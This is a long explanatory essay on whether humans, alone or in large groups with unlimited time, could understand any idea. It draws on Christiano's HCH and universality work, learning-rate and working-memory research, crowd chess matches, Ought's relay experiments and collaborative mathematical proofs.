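Christiano agreed that dividing up the work couldn't achieve more than one person thinking for as long as he liked. But he expected that people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each had only a short time. In a related discussion he explained how a group might use a theory too large for any member to learn. One person could be responsible for one condition the theory has to meet and another for a second, while a third worked with "the theory that meets both".

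A toy example shows how this could work. Ann knows that a secret number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. Ben knows that it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11. Cal knows neither rule, but he can ask each of them whether any number up to 100 fits. He finds that only 58 fits both rules. Cal has the right answer but can't say why it is right, and he had to find it by trial and error because only the others knew the rules.

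Yudkowsky had earlier offered calculus as an example of knowledge that a group couldn't spread across short-lived members. Christiano answered that people can distribute anything they can write down formally, and that intuition only helps someone get more quickly to results they could reach by following the formal rules. For example, a group can use the product rule to differentiate x² sin x without any member knowing what a derivative is. The rule is that the derivative of uv is u′v + uv′, where the dash marks a derivative. One person asks a colleague for the derivative of x², which is 2x, and another for the derivative of sin x, which is cos x. She then puts these into the rule and gets 2x sin x + x² cos x.

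This answer works better for using calculus than for inventing it, because somebody had to think of the derivative before there could be a rule for it. Christiano suggested that a group could replace insight with a search through a huge number of suggestions. If an invention required fifteen choices with ten options each, the group would have a million billion combinations to try, which would fit in an unlimited tree but is too many for eight billion people. The group would also have to recognise a good suggestion. For Hessian-free optimization that is fairly easy, since anyone can time how quickly a network learns. It is much less clear how people who know only algebra would recognise that the derivative was worth having.

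Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can divide mental work. He thought the way to settle this was to run experiments, and he hoped they could find simple tasks on which they expected different results.

### When a group knows everything a computation knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asked whether large enough teams of humans could carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some kinds of reasoning work even though humans fundamentally can't understand them. To make the question precise, he needed a way to compare what a group knows with what a computation knows, even if the computation can't express its knowledge in language.

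An observer can ask a group what it believes, but she has to infer what a computation believes by interpreting what it does. If a program outputs 1 for 113,327 but would have output 0 if that number were not prime, she can say the program knows it is prime. If a program plays chess, she can assume it is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position. Christiano allowed any reasonable interpretation of a computation, and he required the group to be better informed than the computation under every such interpretation.

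He then defined "better informed" from the observer's point of view. Let E stand for her own expectations, E₁ for the group's and E₂ for the program's. The group dominates the program if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about E₁ and E₂,

E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

This means that whatever she learns about the two sets of beliefs, her best estimate of X equals her best estimate of the group's answer. For example, let X be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose the group's answer is 0.7 and the program outputs 0.2. If she hears both figures and settles on 0.7, she thinks the group has already taken account of any useful information in the program, whereas settling on 0.6 would mean she thinks the group has missed some.

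No group of fixed size could dominate every program, so Christiano let the group grow with the program it has to match. He hoped that a group with c times the resources of a computation would dominate it, for some fixed number c. If c were 10, the group would need to put in ten million hours to dominate a computation equivalent to a million hours of work. He called a system that can do this for every computation "ascription universal". This is a claim about what a group can do given enough time, but unlike Deutsch's idea of a universal explainer, it also limits the resources the group can use.

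Christiano tried the definition on programs that people trust because the programs' past predictions were good. One such program might make deductions from rules, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. A group could follow the deductions, see that the rules account for the past data, and come to believe the rules.

Another program might simulate a room atom by atom, with Alice and Bob inside. An observer could reasonably say that the program has beliefs about Alice and Bob, although it tracks only atoms. To match those beliefs, the group would have to discover which atoms make up Alice and how their movements correspond to what she says and does.

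Christiano's most difficult example is a program that fills in a large table of numbers by a mathematical rule and reads its forecast from one cell. The other cells might stand for facts about the world, but they have no labels. The group would have to guess what they stand for, then check whether the guess explained both the limits that the rule puts on the numbers and the success of the forecasts. Christiano hoped the right guess wouldn't be much harder to find than the program had been, though he called his reasoning speculative.

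Christiano was most worried about computations that simply work, because he doubted that every good method of reasoning has a clear argument in its favour. A group might use such a method's record to judge how far to trust it, and work out what its results implied, without learning why it worked. The group would then meet his definition but lack what most philosophers mean by understanding.

The definition also has a more technical flaw. A commenter pointed out that if the observer has just thought of a random number, the group can't match her expectations about it. To pass, the group would have to know every particular fact the observer knows. Christiano agreed and said he would like a definition that avoided this.

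### Ramanujan's intuition

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu tested the idea on a human expert, the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results in his short life. Many came to him in sudden flashes, which he credited to his family's goddess. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of the results.

One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1 to n. The solver has to find a house x where the house numbers on either side have the same total. A group could easily divide the work. One member could show that x² = n(n + 1)/2, and the others could test the 451 possible values of n. They would find that n is 288 and x is 204.

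Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on. It gave the solutions for streets of every length. The continued fraction for √2 can do this:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …))).

Cutting the continued fraction off at every second stage gives 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. Half the bottom number is the house number, x, and half of one less than the top number is the number of houses, n. So 17/12 gives house 6 on a street of 8, and 577/408 gives house 204 on a street of 288. When a friend asked how he had solved it, Ramanujan said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction. He asked himself which one, and the answer came to mind.

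Zhu thought that explicit, step-by-step reasoning was enough to verify Ramanujan's results. But he saw no reason to expect it to reproduce the intuitions that generated them, and he knew of no mathematician since who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style. If a group had to reproduce those intuitions to know what Ramanujan knew, HCH might fail Christiano's test.

A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* replied that Ramanujan's thinking wasn't wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so a group that could imitate today's best could imitate him. The street puzzle gives this some support. Mathematicians had been solving equations of this kind with continued fractions since the eighteenth century, and number theory courses teach students how to do it. Here Ramanujan's gift was to recognise the right method instantly, and a group with unlimited time wouldn't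 need to be that fast. His more original results would be a harder test, because there was no standard method to recognise.

Another commenter thought a group might be able to take apart a program that reasoned like Ramanujan, find out why it worked, and then reason the same way. But the work required might grow much faster than the size of the program. If it grew with the square, a computation of a million steps would take the group a trillion steps, while Christiano had hoped for perhaps ten million. The group would then fail his test, but this wouldn't refute the claim that a group could understand anything given enough time.

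Christiano accepted that some abilities may be impossible to divide among people. Training may leave a skill in the connections of a person's brain that she can use only when she sees the whole problem. People who each see a small piece can't use that skill and would have to learn it again from the evidence. Something like this happened when Ramanujan died in 1920. Mathematicians kept his notebooks but could no longer draw on his intuition, so they spent decades finding their own proofs of what he had written. Their work shows that a community can establish what one member knew without recovering how he came to know it.

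### Why more people do not replace more time

People who divide a task don't always finish it sooner. In a treasure hunt with 64 clues, each clue gives the location of the next. If no team has time to follow all 64, one can follow the first 32 and tell a second team where to begin. Together they can finish a hunt that neither could finish alone, but the second team has to wait for the first, so the hunt takes as long as it would take a single team with enough time.

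A much larger group could finish faster by posting someone at every possible hiding place. Each person reads the clue there and contacts the person at the place it leads to, who tells them where the next clue leads. Everyone then knows the result of two steps. After another round they know the result of four, and after six rounds the result of 64. So how much work has to happen in sequence depends on the method as well as the problem, but the faster method here requires someone to know all the hiding places in advance.

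Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to estimate what they can gain from extra processors, shows how much the sequential part matters. If people can divide a share p of a task equally among N workers, and have to do the rest in sequence, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/N).

Suppose a research project would take one person 100 years and p is 0.95, so five years of the work have to happen in order. Ten people would finish in 14.5 years and a thousand in just over five. A million would finish in five years and about fifty minutes, about 20 times as fast as one person, and adding billions more would save at most those fifty minutes.

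To match a single mind that does everything 10,000 times faster than a person, a crowd would need a project in which less than one part in 10,000 had to happen in sequence, which is less than four days of a hundred-year project. Amdahl's law also overestimates how much large groups speed up work, because it ignores the time people spend explaining things to one another. A group of ten contains 45 pairs who might need to talk, while a group of a thousand contains 499,500. Large groups do best when the work is a search that people can do independently, such as trying a thousand possible materials for a battery.

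The same problem affects the tree of 1.1 billion people. If everyone asks all ten questions at once, the longest chain is ten people working a day each, so the whole tree can finish in ten days. If each question depends on the answer to the one before, people have to work one after another, and the tree takes three million years. HCH treats the two cases alike because it doesn't count the time people spend waiting for answers. It is therefore useful for considering what humans could understand given unlimited time, but it shows little about whether they could keep up with a faster mind.

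### Ideas that need to be in one head

Groups divide an idea most easily when its parts have short summaries. A lemma may take one line to state and fifty pages to prove, and a colleague who wants to use it needs only the statement. People can then build on a great deal of work they have never read.

Without short summaries, even unlimited time may not help. One participant in the discussion with Christiano worried that scientists who each had a week to work might spend all of it digesting what others had done. Suppose each person in a relay has ten hours, and every hour of new work adds six minutes to what the next person must read. The first person does ten hours of new work, the second nine, the third 8.1, and so on. The total approaches 100 hours but never reaches it, however long the relay continues. One person with a few free weeks could do more. The limit disappears if people can shorten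 the notes as they go, or if each successor needs only some of them.

Some discoveries also depend on noticing a connection between facts that seem unrelated. Suppose a thousand people each know one fact. If the connection involves two facts, they can find it by having every pair talk, which takes 499,500 conversations. If it involves five facts, there are about eight trillion groups to try. Someone who knew all thousand facts might just notice that five of them fit together. A group can get by with fewer conversations if it guesses which facts are likely to be related, but somebody has to know enough about many of them to guess well.

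Machines might have fewer of these difficulties. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* called language a relatively primitive way of passing on knowledge, noting how hard it is to train a student to the level of an unusually accomplished person. If that person's mind were a program, people could copy it and might eventually be able to merge two such minds.

Another commenter asked whether a dangerous AI might be one that doesn't break down into less intelligent AIs spread over time and space. If a more capable mind did break down into parts that each did something a person could understand, and the parts exchanged only short messages, a large enough group of people could do the work of the parts and together understand the mind's ideas. But a mind can also break down into parts that understand nothing, as a human brain does into neurons. Even parts that people could understand might exchange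 too much for anyone to read. If two of them exchanged a billion words in a second, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than seven years to read them.

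## Whether more time makes up for less ability in one person

If one person has to grasp the whole idea, adding people helps only so far, and much depends on what that person can learn. People differ in how easily they learn. Those who think people could understand anything given enough time usually treat this as a difference in speed. Doubters can treat it as a small example of a limit on what a person can understand, as Nagel did when he imagined people whose mental age stays at nine.

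In 1963, the psychologist John Carroll proposed defining a student's aptitude for a task as the time she needs to learn it, which assumes that more time can make up for less ability. Young (2024) disputes the opposite view, which he describes as common, that talent sets hard limits on what people can eventually learn, so that some could never become doctors or physicists.

Because people forget, slower learning can keep someone from ever mastering a subject, even with unlimited time. Suppose one student learns 20 facts a day and another learns 10, and each forgets 1% of what she knows every day. The first student's knowledge levels off at 2,000 facts, when she forgets 20 a day, and the second's levels off at 1,000. If a subject requires knowing 1,500 facts, the second student will never master it. But if regular revision cut her forgetting to 0.5% a day, she could reach 2,000 too.

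### Adults who cannot total a deposit slip

Patel raised the problem in his interview with Deutsch. He said that 21–24% of Americans had scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning that they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing or invent the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, one of its early results. If they couldn't, he suggested, Deutsch's theory that humans are universal explainers would be wrong.

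The smallest version of that algorithm gives an idea of what they would have to learn. A rule f turns 0 or 1 into 0 or 1, and somebody wants to know whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. An ordinary computer has to apply the rule twice. A quantum computer can apply it once, in such a way that the amplitude for reading 0 at the end is

½ × ((−1)^f(0) + (−1)^f(1)).

If the two values are equal, the amplitude is 1 or −1. Its square is 1, so the machine always outputs 0. If they differ, the amplitude is 0 and the machine never does. Anyone who can work with negative numbers and squares can check this. Understanding why the formula holds takes much longer, and inventing the algorithm is harder still.

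Deutsch answered that these adults could learn about quantum computing. He accepted that severe brain damage can put a task out of reach, but said that if 24% of the population can't read a driving licence, the obstacle is "definitely software". He mentioned an acquaintance, Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to do the work of learning it. Deutsch's relatives, who had to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He thinks people who can't read a driving licence are in a similar position, except that they would also have to learn many features of an unfamiliar culture.

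The 24% figure doesn't support Deutsch's conclusion. It suggests the cause isn't a rare defect, but common differences can be physical too. Height, for example, varies across the whole population, mostly for reasons other than injury. The emigrant example is also limited, because nearly every child learns a language, while few people have learned quantum computing.

Patel doubted that these adults had simply made different choices. He asked why they would choose badly paid jobs and low test scores, and thought lower ability was a simpler explanation. Deutsch replied that calling the better jobs "cognitively demanding" assumes the point at issue. He said that in a culture that required fluent Mandarin for most work, Hall would end up in a low-level job, and people might wrongly blame his brain.

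Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families. He said their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly what one would expect from the same person taking the test on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unnoticed trait that affects how parents treat them as small children. Patel objected that parents in different families would all have to be responding to this trait, yet researchers had never found it.

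Patel's explanation is simpler, but it doesn't settle whether more time would help. Twin studies compare people after the schooling they had, so they don't show what another twenty years of patient teaching would do. Even if genes explain most of the difference in scores, people could inherit a slower rate of learning rather than a lower limit on what they can learn. Deutsch made a similar point when he said that software can be genetic without being fixed.

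### Where a threshold would fall

The LessWrong user DragonGod claimed that any sufficiently motivated, well-equipped and intelligent human could understand anything given enough time. A commenter asked whether this was true of someone with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90, and finally at what IQ it became true. They also asked why someone ten points below that threshold would be unable to learn some things, when someone ten points above it would only learn faster.

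The commenter didn't think every human has the full ability to learn anything, because not everyone would invent quantum physics if given eternal youth and a laptop. So if the ability is all-or-nothing, the commenter argued, there must be a sharp boundary between the humans who have it and those who don't. If it comes in degrees, a superintelligence could have more of it than the cleverest human.

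A small difference in ability could create a sharp boundary between people who eventually stop working out new ideas and people who can continue forever. Suppose each idea that a person learns enables her to work out r further ideas on average. If r is 0.9, ten ideas from a teacher lead to 100 in all, and then she stops. If r is 0.99, they lead to 1,000. If r is 1 or more, she can continue forever, and a higher r only makes her faster. A person with a low r could still keep learning for as long as a teacher supplied new ideas, so this boundary would limit only what people can discover on their own.

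Some participants did place the threshold within the human range. One described general intelligence as a yes-or-no property that "reasonably smart" humans have. Another noted that, in evolutionary terms, humans built civilisations almost as soon as the smartest of them could, and suspected that the average person still isn't smart enough to build one. If they are right, the claim that humans could understand anything given enough time might be true of a civilisation, which always includes some people above the threshold, but false of many individuals in it.

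The commenter who had asked about IQ also proposed a thought experiment that removes every limit except ability. A powerful being puts you in a simulated universe with eternal youth, endless resources and everything that humans have ever written. You have to find a way out that a superintelligence would notice quickly. You may bring in other people, but nobody smarter than you. One reader said they couldn't think of a solution, and planned to have many children and found a society. That plan doesn't show that time can replace ability, because some of the descendants might be smarter than their ancestors, which would get around the rule.

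### How much learning rates differ

LA School Report's *Are there really 'fast' & 'slow' learners?* quotes the education researcher Benjamin Bloom, who suggested that most students learn at very similar rates under favourable conditions.

Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, tested this idea on 27 sets of data from educational software. The data covered 1.3 million interactions by nearly 7,000 learners, from primary school to college, in mathematics, science, languages and computing. For each skill, the researchers recorded whether a student got each task right at the first try. They then fitted the equation

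ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bT,

where p is the chance of a right answer and T is the number of times the student has already practised the skill. Her starting level is a, and b is her learning rate. Both numbers combine a typical value with adjustments for the student and the skill.

The typical student began with 65% of answers right and needed about seven rounds of practice to reach 80%. Starting levels varied widely, so a student at the 25th percentile for starting level needed about 13 rounds, while one at the 75th needed about four. Ranking students by learning rate instead gives about eight rounds at the 25th percentile and seven at the 75th.

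In the study, students improved at school and college exercises that they could already do about two times in three. That result is too narrow to support the hope The Hechinger Report took from the study, that "anyone can learn anything they want" with well-designed exercises and some effort. As Carvalho said in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, the software also created favourable conditions, since students were actively answering questions and getting immediate feedback.

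Later studies have found the same pattern in other groups. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, analysed 821,890 answers from more than 15,000 pupils in six mathematics topics. The gap in learning rate between pupils at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 4% to 26% of the average rate, depending on the topic. The researchers work for Carnegie Learning, which makes the tutoring software the pupils used, and warned that the statistical model is new and needs more testing. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* drew on more than 612,000 interactions with a chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students' preparation in mathematics affected what they knew at the start of a topic but made almost no difference to how fast they learned it.

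Critics question whether these studies measure speed of learning properly. Skycak points out in *Critique of Paper* that students may learn a lot from a lesson before they practise. Suppose two students who know nothing about fractions take the same lesson, and then one gets 80% of the exercises right and the other gets 50%. The first has learned much faster, but the equation would count her advantage as a higher starting level.

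Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, found another problem when they reanalysed 26 of the 27 datasets. Students had practised some skills only a few times and others hundreds of times. Suppose one student goes from 60% to 90% in five attempts and another takes ten. If both then stay at 90% for 90 more attempts, a straight line fitted to all of each student's attempts will be almost flat, and the two will seem to learn at nearly the same rate.

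To reduce this effect, Lee and colleagues kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets that allowed a comparison, the estimated spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting levels hardly changed. They concluded that whether students learn at very different rates is still an open question, since the shorter records could be misleading in other ways.

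Even the larger estimate isn't very large for the purposes of the given-time claim. By a rough calculation from the medians that Lee and colleagues report, a student at the 75th percentile learns about 1.8 times as fast as one at the 25th. The slower student could catch up by practising for almost twice as long. That slowdown is tiny compared with the factors of thousands or millions that people discuss for superintelligence, but it could grow if each subject builds on the last. If a student's lead increased by a fifth with every course, she would be about six times as fast after ten courses.

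More practice of the same kind can also bring smaller and smaller gains. In a study of music lessons in Chinese schools, *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, average accuracy rose from 65.6% on the first attempt at a pitch to 70.4% on the fifth, but only to 72.7% on the thirtieth. The pupils may not have reached a permanent limit, since another teaching method might help them. But their slowing progress shows why nobody can assume a learner will keep improving at her early rate.

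### How much a person can hold at once

The evidence for a limit is stronger when a task requires people to hold several things in mind together. In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) suggested that people can handle about seven chunks, where a chunk is anything a person treats as one item, such as a digit or a familiar word. Later research lowered the number. According to *The Magical Mystery Four*, young adults can hold only three to five meaningful items in a central memory store.

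Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, argued that how hard something is to understand depends on how many related things a person has to consider at once. One of their examples is the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." Its nine words are all easy, but most readers lose track because they have to work out who did what to whom all at the same time. The meaning is simple when a writer splits it up: the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept.

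Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, tested the limit with problems that people can't easily split up. They used interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, water may help a plant more in sunlight than in shade. If that difference is greater in sand than in clay, the interaction is three-way, and if it also depends on the species, the interaction is four-way.

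The participants were 30 academics used to interpreting data of this kind. They looked at bar graphs and completed sentences describing the interactions. They were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on five-way ones. Some of them told the researchers "I kept losing information" or "I just lost track", according to *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a summary of the research. The participants could consult the graphs, so having the information on a page wasn't enough by itself.

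The limit isn't exactly the same for everyone. When Halford, Wilson and Phillips asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence, ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way. *Binding Costs in Processing Efficiency as Determinants of Cognitive Ability* notes that people with more working memory tend to reason better.

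The limit also rises during childhood. Most two-year-olds can relate two things at once, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four, according to *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric*. A mind that could relate ten things at once might therefore find obvious some ideas that adults struggle to put together. But the comparison with children is imperfect because adults can write and have learned thousands of concepts that each combine many items into one.

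### What chunks and paper can replace

Speed is a simple example of this packing. Speed is distance divided by time, so a person who thinks about all three has to relate three things, while a driver who looks at a speedometer has only one number to consider. She can then use that number as one part of acceleration, which is the change in speed divided by the time it takes. Acceleration can in turn become one part of force, which is mass times acceleration. Halford and colleagues argued that people can build higher and higher concepts this way without ever relating more than four things at once.

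People can't see the relations inside a chunk while they treat it as one item. A driver can't tell from the speedometer how her speed would change if she covered the same distance in half the time. To work that out, she has to unpack speed into distance and time again. Unpacking is usually easy, but an idea would be much harder to grasp if it depended on the relations inside ten chunks at once. People also need experience to form chunks, so a beginner can't avoid the limit just by learning new words.

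Paper helps in a different way, by letting people divide the work into steps. A plant experiment with five factors, each with two settings, gives 32 results. A student can subtract each result without water from the matching result with water, which leaves 16 differences. She can then subtract the differences in shade from those in sunlight, which leaves eight, and do the same for the other three factors until one number is left. After 31 subtractions she knows the size of the five-way interaction without having looked at more than two numbers at a time, but she may still not understand why the plants behave this way.

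In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Halford said that humans can conceive of at most four dimensions, so they wouldn't be able to understand a five-dimensional world. But mathematics students can work in five dimensions. To find the distance between two points, they square the difference in each of the five coordinates, add the squares and take the square root. Hardly any of them can picture a five-dimensional space, but they can use the theory on new problems. Halford's limit is therefore better evidence that people could never understand such a world intuitively than that they could never have a correct theory of it.

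Some information is lost when it is divided into simpler parts. Halford, Wilson and Phillips gave an example in which John plays tennis at the school and soccer at the park, while Mark plays soccer at both places. Suppose this is split into two lists, one of who plays which game and one of where people play each game. The lists show that John plays soccer and that people play soccer at the school, but not that John never plays soccer there, because that fact depends on the person, the game and the place together.

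A full table would keep the missing fact, and three columns are easy to read. If an idea depended on twenty yes-or-no conditions in this way, the table would need more than a million rows. A person could look up the right answer in any row but might never notice the pattern. A teacher could point out the pattern if it had a short description. Otherwise, a mind that could consider all twenty conditions at once might see something that a human with the table could only look up. Nobody has identified an important idea of this kind, but the experiments don't rule one out.

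Dividing a task into steps also requires somebody to see how it fits together. Halford and colleagues used this puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? People find it hard to decide where to start, but the steps are easy. Five days before Friday is Sunday, which was the day before yesterday. Today is therefore Tuesday, and tomorrow is Wednesday.

Halford and colleagues argued that a person who can't take in the structure of a task can't work out how to divide it and needs somebody to teach her. Limited working memory may therefore prevent people from discovering an idea that they could still follow in steps. The studies of learning rates also tested people on following ideas, because the software chose the exercises and corrected the mistakes, and no student had to discover anything new. With extra time, a slower learner could follow a superintelligence's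 ideas if it broke them into manageable steps and chunks. Extra time would help much less with an idea whose parts she had to consider all at once.

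## What large groups with months or years have worked out

Several chess games come close to testing whether a large group with plenty of time can make up for having less ability. In these games, thousands of players voted on each move against a world champion, with a day or more to decide. The rules decide the result, so nobody has to judge how well the group understood the game.

### Thousands of players against a champion

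On 21 June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then generally considered the world's best chess player, began an internet game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Each pair of moves took two days. Kasparov had 12 hours to move, and four young advisers had another 12 to study his move and write recommendations. His opponents then had 18 hours to discuss and vote, and the organisers spent six checking the votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

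Three years earlier, another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters. The organisers of the 1999 game added the advisers and a forum to avoid another rout. Irina Krush, an adviser aged 15, kept a tree of suggested lines of play and the replies that refuted them, so players could avoid repeating one another's work. Much stronger players began to send her their ideas. The team played every move she recommended from the 10th to the 50th, sometimes against the unanimous advice of the other three advisers.

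A vote by itself doesn't give a group this kind of strength. Suppose 10,001 people choose between two moves without consulting one another. The majority will pick the better move about 98% of the time if each person has a 51% chance of picking it, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 49% chance. Extra voters make a group more likely to choose whatever its typical member tends to choose, and Krush's tree helped because it changed what the typical voter thought.

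The team lost in a seven-piece ending that nobody fully understood at the time and that the chess programs of 1999 handled badly. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) blames the voting system, because the voters ignored the key players' best advice at a key moment. The voters rejected Krush's advice on move 51, but later computer analysis found that the position was still a draw. The first losing mistake came on move 54, when they followed Krush and turned down another adviser's move that would have saved the game. People did work out the right answer, but too late to play it. About two weeks after the game ended, Peter Karrer of Switzerland had written a program that solved this kind of ending, and Krush and another strong player, Ken Regan, used it to prove that the team could have drawn from move 50.

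A larger crowd did better in 2025. Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, played more than 143,000 people on Chess.com from 4 April to 20 May, with 24 hours per move for each side, according to KRDO. TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd forced a draw after 32 moves (The Week in Chess counts 33). The players cast 508,000 votes, or about 16,000 a move, so about one in nine of them voted on a typical move. On the fifth move, 35% chose a bishop move that would have given away a piece, and it fell 700 votes short of being played. Carlsen thought he was slightly better in the opening but said the crowd later "didn't give me a single chance".

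Both matches are imperfect tests of weak players with time against one strong player. The 2025 crowd had five coaches, including a grandmaster and two international masters. By then a free chess program could easily beat Carlsen, so a few voters who consulted one and argued for its moves on the forum could have changed the result. In 1999 the team used chess programs openly, while Kasparov had two assistants and later admitted he had read the team's forum during the game. A draw is also easier than a win, because the crowd only has to avoid serious mistakes.

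The gap in ability was also small compared with the gaps people imagine between humans and a superintelligence. Under chess's rating system, a player rated 200 points below an opponent can expect to score about a quarter of the points, and one rated 800 points below about 1%. The matches suggest that a well-organised crowd with strong members can close a gap of around 200 rating points, but they provide no evidence about much larger gaps.

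### Ten minutes each

Ought, an organisation that studies how to divide up reasoning, tested groups whose members had very little time and might never see the whole problem, whereas every voter in a chess match can see the whole board. Christiano had hoped such experiments would help settle his argument with Yudkowsky.

From September to November 2018, Ought ran relays on problems from Project Euler, a website of math puzzles that people solve by writing programs. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen them. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

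The longest relay had 41 players. They made substantial progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant recalled spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes on some problems. The same participant made the most progress when earlier players had left a small job that anyone could do without knowing the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

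The relays are weak evidence against dividing up problems. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and 48 hours divided among 40 problems comes to 72 minutes each. Many relays therefore stopped before even an efficient group would have finished. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relays with people working alone, and they thought players might improve as they learned to divide the work.

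Ought then turned from solving problems to judging arguments. In its experiment (Ought 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations as counterevidence. Each judge saw one step and estimated the probability that it held. If the combined estimate for any step was too low, the group rejected the whole claim.

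The judges assessed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With two levels of supporting argument, the group was right about 34 of the 49 (69%). It accepted one false claim and rejected 14 true ones. Ought picked the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to 55% under another rule it tried.

One of the false claims was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. The clues to their real age were scattered through the review and were hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. Anyone who read the whole page could have worked out that the characters were adults.

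When every step must pass, longer sound arguments are also more likely to be rejected. If judges correctly accept a sound step 90% of the time, a four-step argument passes about 66% of the time, but a forty-step argument passes only about 1.5% of the time. Asking more judges about each step would help if they made different mistakes, but much less if they all lacked the same piece of context, as they did with the activists. Ought expected larger trees to allow for more of these subtleties, but its data didn't show a clear difference between one level of argument and two.

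Later research has mostly used AI models. The resources listed in Ought's *Factored Cognition* end in 2022 with tools for language models, and *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, George and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to questions about science. People still take part in some trials. *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) describes separate tasks in which people split up a question, answer its parts, or combine answers to the parts without seeing the original text. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model splits up each question and people answer the parts where its confidence is below 80%. Nobody seems to have run the most direct test of Christiano's idea, in which hundreds of people would work in short turns for months on a subject that none of them knew.

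### A proof shared among a hundred mathematicians

Mathematicians have divided up much larger problems, though each of them had a career to work on their part rather than ten minutes. The best-known example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group in this sense is a collection, like the shuffles in Abel's theorem, in which any two shuffles done in a row give another shuffle in the collection and every shuffle can be undone. Many groups are built from smaller ones, much as 12 is 2 × 2 × 3. Simple groups, like prime numbers, can't be broken down further. The calculation for five objects gets stuck at a collection of 60 shuffles, which is a simple group.

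The classification theorem lists every finite simple group. Each belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ members. About a hundred mathematicians worked out the proof, mostly between the 1950s and the early 1980s, in several hundred papers that run to more than 10,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the effort, announced in 1983 that it was finished. But the proof of one large case was incomplete, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith completed it in 2004 in about 1,200 pages.

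Few people, if any, have ever known the whole proof in detail. But a specialist who read five pages every working day could finish its 10,000 pages in eight years, so length alone doesn't stop one person from learning it. Most mathematicians would rather spend those years on other work, and they can apply the theorem without reading the proof because the list it provides is short.

A community can also lose understanding. Much of the original proof is hard to follow without help from the people who wrote it, and many of them have retired or died. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore began a simpler and more orderly version. Its first volume appeared in 1994, and further volumes were still coming out in the 2020s. If nobody finishes such work, later mathematicians might still have the theorem without knowing why it is true.

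### A proof that most experts reject

The abc conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let r be the product of all the different primes that divide any of the three. For 4 + 7 = 11, those primes are 2, 7 and 11, so r is 154, which is far bigger than c. For 1 + 8 = 9, the primes are 2 and 3, so r is only 6. According to the conjecture, cases where r is much smaller than c are rare. More exactly, for any ε greater than 0, however small, only finitely many cases satisfy

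c > r^(1 + ε).

In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture with his new inter-universal Teichmüller theory. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix went to Kyoto to discuss it with him and concluded that one essential step, Corollary 3.12, doesn't follow from what comes before. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified the theory by treating certain copies of objects as identical when the theory has to keep them separate. In 2021 a journal based at his own institute published the papers, but most number theorists still don't accept the proof. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit, in *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, wrote that mathematicians had lost interest, apart from a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham.

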